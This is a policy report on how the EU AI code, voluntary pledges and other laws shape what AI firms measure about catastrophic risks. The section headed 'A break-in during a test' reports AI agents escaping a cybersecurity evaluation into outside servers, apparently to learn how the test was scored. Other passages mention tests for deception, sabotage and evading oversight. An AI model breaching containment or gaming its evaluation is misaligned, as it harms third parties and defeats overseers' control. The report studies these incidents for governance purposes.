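The existing-practice hypothesis therefore explains the safety frameworks and published summaries well, but external evaluation less well. If all the providers had already been commissioning outside tests of every systemic risk, they would have had little reason to call the duty onerous or ask the chairs to make it optional.

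## What do AI firms measure now that the EU AI code applies?

Signatories of the EU AI code must assess four specified risks, but they choose most of the tests themselves. The duties behind the code have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the first reports they published during that year, leading firms gave many figures on biology and hacking, relied more on judgement for loss of control, and said little about harmful manipulation.

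### How much did public benchmarks cover?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can rerun cheaply. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked whether well-known benchmarks test what the code asks firms to consider. From the code they took 13 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. They reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported, chose five, and added a newer set of expert-written questions called Humanity's Last Exam. They sorted the 194,955 questions in these six sets as follows:

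1. Researchers labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested.
2. Three language models labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the researchers, scoring 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.
3. Gemini labelled all the questions.
4. The researchers decided which labels were relevant to each specified risk, because the code has no explicit list of this kind, and added up the counts.

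| Specified risk | Questions counted as relevant | Share of all questions | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN threats |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

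The 88.2 per cent for harmful manipulation is misleading. Nearly all of it comes from questions about bias and hallucination (presenting false information as fact). Most of the hallucination questions come from a large collection of exam questions, because Prandi and colleagues counted any factual question that a model could get wrong as a test of hallucination. Only 0.3 per cent of the questions test manipulation itself. The total also counts some questions more than once because they have several labels.

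The loss-of-control figure is inflated too. Of the 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still resist being shut down.

By contrast, more than 56,000 questions test for discriminatory bias, about 96 per cent of them from a single benchmark. The chairs had dropped discrimination from the main list of risks and kept loss of control, so the final list did not reflect how many ready-made tests existed for each risk. Prandi and colleagues published their counts a month after the code, but all the benchmarks were older than its final text. The counts are therefore a useful baseline but can't show whether the code changed what firms measure.

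The study probably understates what firms were already testing. Its survey lists biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio among those that OpenAI and Anthropic used, but the researchers did not include them in the six sets. They also left out coding benchmarks, which can be relevant to automated AI research. The check on Gemini's accuracy barely tests the rarest labels. If 17 questions in the whole collection concern CBRN threats, a sample like theirs would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of including any of them.

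Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that firms also commission specialised tests, which are often confidential, but argue that the public can't hold firms accountable for their results on tests it can't see. This is a fair concern about public accountability, though keeping the tests secret can also stop developers from training models on the questions.

### What the first reports under the code measured

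Firms' own reports give a better picture of their testing. The table compares flagship models that three signatories released in the code's first months, using the system cards and safety reports published with each model.

| Specified risk | OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Scores on biology tests | Scores on biology tests and trials with people | Test scores and expert review |
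| Cyber offence | Hacking challenges and simulated networks | Hacking challenges, with no formal threshold | Hacking challenges, with a threshold |
| Loss of control | AI research tasks, and tests of autonomy and deception | AI research tasks, a staff survey, and tests for deception and sabotage | AI research tasks, and exploratory tests of stealth and self-awareness |
| Harmful manipulation | No persuasion test | Checks on whether the model deceives or manipulates users | Experiments on changing people's beliefs |

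Firms report most individual results as numbers but use judgement to draw conclusions from them. OpenAI classed GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges but had not reached the level at which Google would consider the risk critical. No formula connects that score to the decision, so someone has to judge whether the challenges resemble a real attack.

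Assessing loss of control depends even more on judgement. To help decide whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic asked 18 of its own staff who used the model heavily, and none thought it could. They knew the model well, but they also worked for the firm that wanted to release it. METR, an independent evaluator, produced a more objective figure for GPT-5. It estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take skilled people about two hours and 17 minutes. Later models can do much longer tasks. Such estimates measure how much a model can do alone, but not whether it would escape control.

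All three firms used external evaluators. SecureBio tested GPT-5's knowledge of biology, a security company tested its hacking ability, and METR and Apollo Research tested it for autonomy and deception. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and had early access to Gemini 3 Pro. But the practice can't be attributed to the code, because these firms were already working with outside evaluators before it.

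### Harmful manipulation as a test case

Manipulation is a good test of whether naming a risk leads firms to measure it, because firms disagreed about it before the code.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a severe risk from December 2023 and published results. In 2024 it compared political messages written by GPT-4o with messages written by people. GPT-4o's messages were not more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium. In later tests, a model played a con artist trying to get money from another model. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. It then signed the code, but GPT-5's system card contained no persuasion test.

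In September 2025, less than two months after announcing that it would sign the code, Google added manipulation to the risks covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. It then measured how much conversations with Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and concluded that the model was below the framework's critical level for manipulation.

Anthropic considered the risk of manipulation in October 2024 but left it out of its commitments because it judged that persuasive AI was not well enough understood. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks of February 2025 also left manipulation out.

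Google's change is consistent with the code having an effect, though its researchers had been publishing work on manipulation since 2024 and might have added the category anyway. OpenAI's change is harder to explain that way. But signatories send full Model Reports to the AI Office and can choose to publish only summaries, so OpenAI may have tested GPT-5 for manipulation without telling the public. If it did, the code led to a measurement that only officials could check.

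OpenAI had already used several tests, so a lack of methods doesn't explain why it stopped publishing results. It's less clear whether those tests measured the right thing, because getting another model to hand over pretend money is weak evidence that a model can manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Experiments with people are more convincing but expensive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of people would change their minds on an issue after reading an ordinary leaflet and 12 per cent after talking to a model. Across 10 million conversations, the model would change 200,000 more minds than the leaflet. To detect the difference reliably, a firm would need about 3,800 people in each group, and it would have to repeat the experiment for other topics and languages. The cost hypothesis therefore fits this risk fairly well, since harmful manipulation can be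 measured, but measuring it well costs far more than a quiz.

The code has at least kept manipulation on the regulator's agenda. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that a panel of independent experts, appointed in June 2026 to help with enforcement, discussed its first work on all four specified risks in November 2026. The panel grouped manipulation with "socio-technical risks".

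### How outsiders score the firms' frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 company frameworks they assessed between 8 and 35 per cent. They calculated that a company adopting the best practice from these frameworks on every criterion would score 52 per cent. A code that copied the strongest existing promises would therefore still leave nearly half of their standard unmet. Commonly missing elements included a quantitative limit on acceptable risk and a systematic search for unknown risks.

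The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades companies on a wider range of conduct. For its December 2025 index, it collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies and asked independent reviewers to grade each company. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control and similar dangers.

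In both scorings, the firms do worst on the least familiar risks. But both rely largely on what companies publish, so a firm that tests thoroughly and publishes little may score lower than one that publishes a good policy and ignores it. Neither can show how much the code improved the firms' practices, because neither compares signatories with similar firms that refused to sign.

### A break-in during a test

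In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* quotes OpenAI as calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident". METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. A test for one specified risk, cyber offence, had led to an example of another, loss of control. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

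The code requires firms to assess a model's risks and finish their safety framework before they put the model on the market. It is less clear whether the Commission can punish a firm for what happens during that work. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before release, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exclusion covers the firms' tests. A voluntary code can't extend the Act, so if they are right, the Commission may have no power to enforce the code's duties when such an escape is most likely.

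The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines this kind of testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape bears little resemblance to that.

The Commission may have a better argument. People familiar with the inquiry said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A firm that releases a model must have assessed its risks properly, and an escape during testing is evidence about whether it did. This argument works best for models the firm has since released. If a firm keeps a model for its own use, the Commission would find the exemption harder to overcome.

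Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that people can set clear boundaries around an AI system when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Agents that cause harm while their developer is still deciding whether to release them do not fit this assumption. But Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* reports Commission Vice-President Virkkunen as saying that existing legislation can deal with such systems.

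### Did the firms have to report it?

OpenAI notified the Commission of the break-in, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Writing for a training company, Hennis doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that this report was compulsory.

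The disagreement comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which depends on the harm done. If an agent breaks into a company's systems but damages nothing, the break-in may fall outside the definition, however alarming the agent's behaviour. The code is somewhat wider, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but firms still have to decide which breaches are serious.

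OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The number of formal reports could therefore stay low even if models escaped more often.

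### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission started cautiously. Just before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, an official said the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. An association of small technology companies complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face break-in with "silence".

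The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they protect a model from theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

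The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. The duty to publish a summary is easy to enforce because an official can see at once whether one exists. Far fewer firms make models advanced enough to fall under the safety duties, so the difference in numbers doesn't prove that the Commission cares more about copyright.

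Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but Constantin writes that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. With help from the scientific panel, it asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

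That question goes beyond the code's routine reporting. A firm can count its containment breaches with modest effort, and the count provides evidence about loss of control that a benchmark cannot. The count would need context, since a firm that runs more tests or looks harder for escapes will probably find more. But the example suggests that at least one useful measure of this risk was available, and that officials asked for it only after models had escaped.

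The Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter summarises an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check firms' claims, including their evaluation results. An earlier edition, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

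Some of the Commission's work clarifies existing duties. The AI Office held a workshop on what would make an external evaluator qualified and independent, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An agreed standard could make it harder for a firm to skip outside testing by saying it found no suitable evaluator. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of who within a firm is responsible for managing risk. It interprets the code without revising it, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning four roles, from overseeing risks to checking that the controls work.

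In early December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. They could end in fines and would give the Commission its first chance to defend its view of the research exemption.

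## What did AI pledges without a law behind them ask firms to measure?

Between 2023 and 2026, many of the firms covered by the EU AI code also agreed to pledges with no law behind them, which they could refuse or ignore without risking a fine. The pledges made at the White House in 2023 and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large democracies both covered biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. At Seoul in 2024, firms promised to define which risks would be intolerable. These texts included such dangers even though firms should have found it easier to keep awkward subjects out of them than out of the EU AI code. Only the pledges from India's AI summit in February 2026 left such dangers out.

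### Who wrote the pledges?

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in 2024. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists commitments that "companies are making" but doesn't record who drafted them.

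In October 2023, the G7 governments issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which calls on organisations to follow eleven actions. Some passages repeat, almost word for word, the White House text that firms had already accepted, including one on guarding against insiders as carefully as firms protect their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, Inflection AI praised the code for building on the White House commitments.

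Firms also helped design the system for reporting on the G7 code. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed a questionnaire with input from businesses, academics and civil society groups. Twenty organisations tested it in summer 2024, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with sixteen companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the text, lists the eight White House commitments in shortened form as "current best practices", which fits the existing-practice hypothesis.

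India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) describes them as a collaboration between global AI companies and Indian developers. None of the four texts was published in successive drafts, as the EU AI code was, so outsiders can't see which duties a firm or government removed.

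### What the texts required

The White House and G7 texts rely heavily on red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing.

| | White House, 2023 | G7 code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | India, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; control of physical systems; self-replication; bias | Similar risks, plus nuclear weapons, models that train other models, disinformation and chain reactions | "Severe risks", which firms define | None |
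| Tests required | Internal and external red-teaming of major new models | Internal and external tests at several stages | Risk assessment before release, with external tests "as appropriate" | Tests in under-represented languages and cultures |
| Who sets thresholds | Nobody | Nobody | Each firm, with outside input | Nobody |
| What firms publish | Reports on major new models, including safety evaluations | Reports on major new models, including red-teaming results | A safety framework by February 2025 | Anonymised summaries of how people use AI |
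| Who checks | Nobody named | The OECD publishes firms' own reports | Firms explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" | Firms are expected to report through the G7 system |

The companies' agreements with the White House did not specify what would happen if a company broke its commitments. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reports that Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, said the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce them.

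The July 2023 text also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could sign and have no testing duties until it built such a model.

The Seoul pledge on thresholds was the most demanding. Each firm had to set in advance the threshold at which a risk would be intolerable, and promise not to develop or deploy a model if the firm couldn't keep the risk below it. Firms could define the threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or by the safeguards in place. One firm might set its limit at a model that helps novices build a biological weapon and another at a given probability of mass death, and an outsider could not easily tell which was stricter.

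Firms set their own thresholds partly because governments had not agreed on any. At the same summit, 27 countries promised to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an expert survey and public consultation on thresholds. By then, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had published their own.

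### Tests without numbers

Sorted by kind of measure, the pledges look like this:

| Pledge | Documentation measures | Activity measures | Model tests | Outcome measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Reports, reward schemes for finding flaws | Sharing information | Red-teaming for the listed risks | None |
| G7 | Risk policies, reports | Sharing information | Tests before and after release | None, but firms should record incidents |
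| Seoul | Safety frameworks, assigned responsibilities | Investing in risk management | Checks of how close a model is to a threshold | None |
| India | Published summaries of use | None | Performance across languages | None for harm |

None of the texts specifies a minimum number of tests, a pass mark or a target for reducing harm. The vagueness hypothesis predicts this, but the lack of numbers may also reflect the state of the science in 2023, when the White House text called safety evaluation an "open area of scientific inquiry".

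India's usage data show what customers do with AI, rather than how much safety work a firm has done or whether anyone came to harm, so they don't fit any of the four kinds well. Combined with employment figures, they could help measure job losses, an outcome the other pledges don't cover.

### Sixteen companies, 30 indicators

The most detailed study of whether firms kept their word is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all sixteen signatories as follows:

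1. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words.
2. They collected what each company had published by the end of 2024.
3. Two researchers independently gave each company a 1 on an indicator if the public evidence was sufficient, and a 0 if it wasn't. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53 per cent, and scores ranged from 13 per cent for Apple to 83 per cent for OpenAI. Among the eight commitments, watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content scored highest, at 92 per cent, followed by public reporting at 64 per cent. Red-teaming averaged 35 per cent, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 per cent.

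The commitment to protect model weights scored lowest, whether its average was the 17 per cent in Wang and colleagues' abstract or the 23 per cent in their results. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in the detailed table.

The individual indicators are more revealing than the averages.

| Duty | Kind of measure | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
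|---|---|---:|
| Report what the model can do | Documentation | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Activity | 16 |
| Have outsiders red-team the model | Model test | 8 |
| Red-team the model internally | Model test | 7 |
| Publish safety evaluations | Documentation | 5 |
| Red-team for all the listed risks | Model test | 2 |
| Share non-public information with government | Activity | 2 |

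### Did firms keep the duties that were easy to check?

Companies did not consistently do better on the pledges that outsiders could easily check. Every company described its models' abilities, while only two showed that they had tested for every risk on the list. But eleven had not published their safety evaluations, which anyone can check. Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, although such a scheme is easy to check because it is useless unless people know about it.

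Commercial benefit explains the pattern better. A company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score on this indicator to market forces. Joining a forum took little effort, and every company earned the point for it by belonging to the same US government consortium.

The score for watermarking, the highest of any commitment, is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and so met the commitment automatically. This gave each of them four points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total. Among the companies that did make such models, the average was about 84 per cent, still higher than for any other commitment.

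The study's method also favours duties that companies can be publicly seen to meet. A company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero for protecting its weights, even though only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their compliance. A low score therefore shows a lack of public evidence but does not prove that the company broke its promise. Some duties may not have applied at all, because the researchers scored each company's flagship model whether or not it was powerful enough to be covered by the July text.

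The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments matched the first group's business practices better, as the existing-practice hypothesis predicts. The first group also contained most of the largest developers, which may simply have published more. Because nobody scored the companies before July 2023, the study can't show how much the commitments changed what the companies did.

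### What happened to the Seoul frameworks?

The easiest Seoul pledge to check was to publish a safety framework by February 2025, since anyone could look for it online. Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A clear pledge with a deadline was therefore not enough to make every firm comply.

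The other twelve had frameworks of very uneven quality, with a median score of 18 per cent in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. The Seoul text said it should be possible to assess whether a firm's thresholds had been breached. But every firm scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

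The median score for governance, which covers matters such as audits and who takes decisions, was 20 per cent, hardly better than the 17 per cent for analysing risks. Governance should have been easier, because other industries have long experience of it and an inspector can readily check whether a firm has a risk officer. Seven of the twelve firms scored zero on internal audit. Firms that signed the Seoul text had promised only accountability frameworks and clear responsibilities, so a signatory without an auditor hadn't necessarily broken its promise.

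Firms had also promised to publicly explain any changes in their approach. Stelling and colleagues found that some weakened their commitments without a clear justification. This is more troubling than a low score, because writing an explanation takes little effort and needs no new science.

### Reports that nobody ranks

The G7 code has produced more reports than evidence of compliance. The OECD opened its reporting system in February 2025 and received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that appearing on the OECD's list is not an endorsement or certification.

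In the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, an article on the first 20 organisations to report, participants "strongly object" to ranking the reports because it could penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that openly describes its failures might rank below one that hides them. But the article acknowledges that the reports are sometimes hard to compare, which makes it difficult for the public to identify a careless developer. Some organisations found the exercise useful internally because it made their technical, legal and executive staff talk to each other.

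The OECD (2026) released a simpler version in May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized businesses. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Model developers and organisations that only use AI get different questions, so widening the membership needn't make the questions for OpenAI less demanding. Each organisation still describes its own work.

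### From biological weapons to Hindi

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen developers signed the Indian commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised insights into how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The usage data are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so it is too early to judge compliance.

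*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes two reactions to the summit. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that child safety, national security and loss of control "didn't make it to the official outcome", although delegates had discussed them urgently in the corridors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the fact that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

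Testing in more languages can matter for safety because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. But the published descriptions of the commitment emphasize reliability and access rather than these failures.

Governments' own summit declarations changed in the same direction. Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in each:

| Summit | References to "AI safety" |
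|---|---:|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 |

The decline in word counts is evidence that governments' priorities changed, because governments negotiated and endorsed these declarations. Word counts are a crude measure, though, and the New Delhi declaration does discuss "secure and trusted AI". India wanted to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries. The United States had also changed course, and its delegation in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI. Even Britain, which had started the summits, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

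The firms' behaviour elsewhere suggests that their commitments depended largely on what the host government asked for. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU AI code, which covers biological attacks and loss of control, about six months before they signed the Indian commitments. The AI Act would have bound them even if they hadn't signed the code, but they had also accepted duties on severe risks at the White House and in Seoul, where no law applied.

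Bargaining power may still have played a part. The Indian duties suited the firms, which already hold usage data in their logs and can sell more if their models work well in Hindi or Tamil. Since early 2025, Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use its models, and Nolan reports that India had become its second-largest market. The government was also courting investors, and announced more than $200 billion of expected investment at the summit. A government seeking investment has less reason to press companies on unwelcome subjects. Without drafts, nobody outside the talks can tell whether India proposed stronger safety duties and the firms refused them, but the public evidence points more to the governments' priorities than to the firms' bargaining power.

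The New Delhi commitments also did not cancel the earlier ones. A company that signed at both Seoul and New Delhi still had its Seoul promise on intolerable risks to keep, even if that promise no longer got much attention at the summits.

### Pledges that later became law

The best defence of these pledges is that they prepared for binding rules. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards enforceable obligations, and companies intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues. The G7 likewise offered its code as guidance while governments developed more lasting rules.

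Safety frameworks are the strongest example. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit gave other firms a deadline. Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The EU AI code then required frameworks from signatories with covered models, and California has since required large developers to publish them. Legislators could point to a dozen companies that already had a framework, which made it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

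A pledge can also outlast a binding rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some developers to share safety test results with the government. His successor revoked it, but nobody withdrew the White House commitments, as Wang and colleagues note. It is unclear how much this protects the public, since a company that stopped following the commitments would face no penalty.

The EU AI code kept weaknesses as well as strengths from the earlier pledges. In Seoul, firms promised to set their own thresholds, and under the code they still define the tiers at which a risk becomes unacceptable. But the code goes well beyond the pledges on external evaluation. It makes outside tests the default for every systemic risk, whereas firms had promised in Seoul to consider them "as appropriate".

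## Do rules written without the firms measure more?

Rules written in other ways often have the same gaps as jointly drafted codes, so a gap in a joint code is not by itself evidence against joint drafting. Britain's online safety regulator writes its own codes but leaves out measures it cannot justify as effective and proportionate. The binding AI laws in California and New York don't require the external evaluation that the EU AI code makes the default. Older research on American polluters and German banks suggests that who produces the numbers can matter as much as who writes the rules.

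### How a measure gets into Ofcom's codes

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, writes codes under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content. Firms can comment on the drafts, but Ofcom doesn't need their agreement. It consulted industry, charities and campaigners before publishing the first codes, as its *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) describes. The codes came into force in March 2025, according to a UK government memorandum.

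A service that follows every relevant measure in a code has a "safe harbour", meaning that Ofcom must treat it as complying with the law. A service can choose other measures, but it must record them and explain how they meet its duties.

Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures* lists what the regulator weighs before it includes a measure:

- how common and how serious the harm is;
- how well the measure works against it;
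- what the measure costs, directly and indirectly;
- how it affects privacy and freedom of expression;
- what new risks it might create.

Ofcom estimates what a measure would cost a provider that doesn't yet use it. It therefore doesn't treat a measure as cheap merely because the largest platforms already have it. Ofcom can still approve an expensive measure, even if it might drive some services out of the UK. Ofcom's *Introduction, our duties and navigating the Statement* adds that the law requires an assessment of the effect on small businesses.

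Evidence is often the harder test, because Ofcom may know that a harm exists without knowing which remedy works or what side effects it would have. Unless a measure comes directly from the Act, Ofcom recommends it only when it believes it can justify it. This favours established tools such as hash matching, which Ofcom, like the Australian regulator, requires some services to use to find known child abuse images. Ofcom is less likely to require a specific method when the technology is still changing, which would count against most tests for catastrophic AI risks.

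The safe harbour also limits which measures the code can include. Because following the code counts as obeying the law, Ofcom must be able to tell whether a provider has carried out each measure. The Online Safety Act Network, a civil society group, proposed a measure requiring services to address every risk found in their own risk assessments. Ofcom refused because it could not assess the impact of a measure without knowing what compliance would involve. As a result, a service must look for all its risks but can qualify for the safe harbour without effectively reducing each one. Ofcom did strengthen the measures on internal accountability and audit to cover the remaining risks.

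The EU AI code offers no safe harbour of this kind, so its chairs had more freedom to include open-ended duties. A regulator that writes a code alone but must guarantee that following it is enough to comply with the law may be under more pressure to choose measures that are easy to check.

### The argument over Ofcom's evidence

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, compared Ofcom's standard of proof to the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The Online Safety Act Network also objected to Ofcom's evidence threshold and its approach to proportionality. Several groups wanted Ofcom to act on a suspected risk even when there was little evidence that a remedy worked. 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, criticised a "fixation" on evidence from providers. If firms hold most of the evidence on what works, they can influence a code without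 helping to write it.

Ofcom had reasons for caution. Some possible remedies involve surveillance or banning users, and a mistaken measure could harm innocent people. Waiting for a more ambitious package would also have delayed the whole regime, because the duties on services took effect only with the codes. Ofcom planned to add measures later, including hash matching for intimate images shared without consent.

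5Rights Foundation's *Holes not fixed* objected that the final text required companies to take down illegal content only where this was "technically feasible", and that Ofcom still gave business costs too much weight.

Google, Meta, Reddit and other firms complained that the proposals were too prescriptive, as the vagueness hypothesis predicts. But some charities also feared that detailed rules would encourage box-ticking. Ofcom ended up with a mixture. Its measure on performance targets, for example, leaves providers considerable freedom in how to carry it out. A more demanding measure requires some services to collect extra safety data when they test changes to the systems that recommend content.

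### California and New York drop the outside audit

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first US state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) summarises its four main duties for developers:

1. publish a safety framework;
2. publish a report before making a new model available;
3. send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
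4. report critical safety incidents.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. These are close to three of the four specified risks in the EU AI code. The legislators could have chosen other risks, but they chose several of the same hard-to-measure ones as the code's chairs.

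SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to put their report into practice. A California State Assembly analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The experts recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final law does not require them.

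New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to commission an annual independent audit and publish a redacted report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. In March 2026 she signed amendments that removed the audit requirement. They also removed a ban on deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

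An audit of this kind checks whether a firm followed its own safety rules, while an external evaluation tests the model. The table shows where each text requires outsiders to be involved.

| | EU AI code | California's SB 53 | New York's final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation of models | The default for every systemic risk, with exemptions | Not required, but large developers must report how far outsiders took part | Not required, but large developers must report how far outsiders took part |
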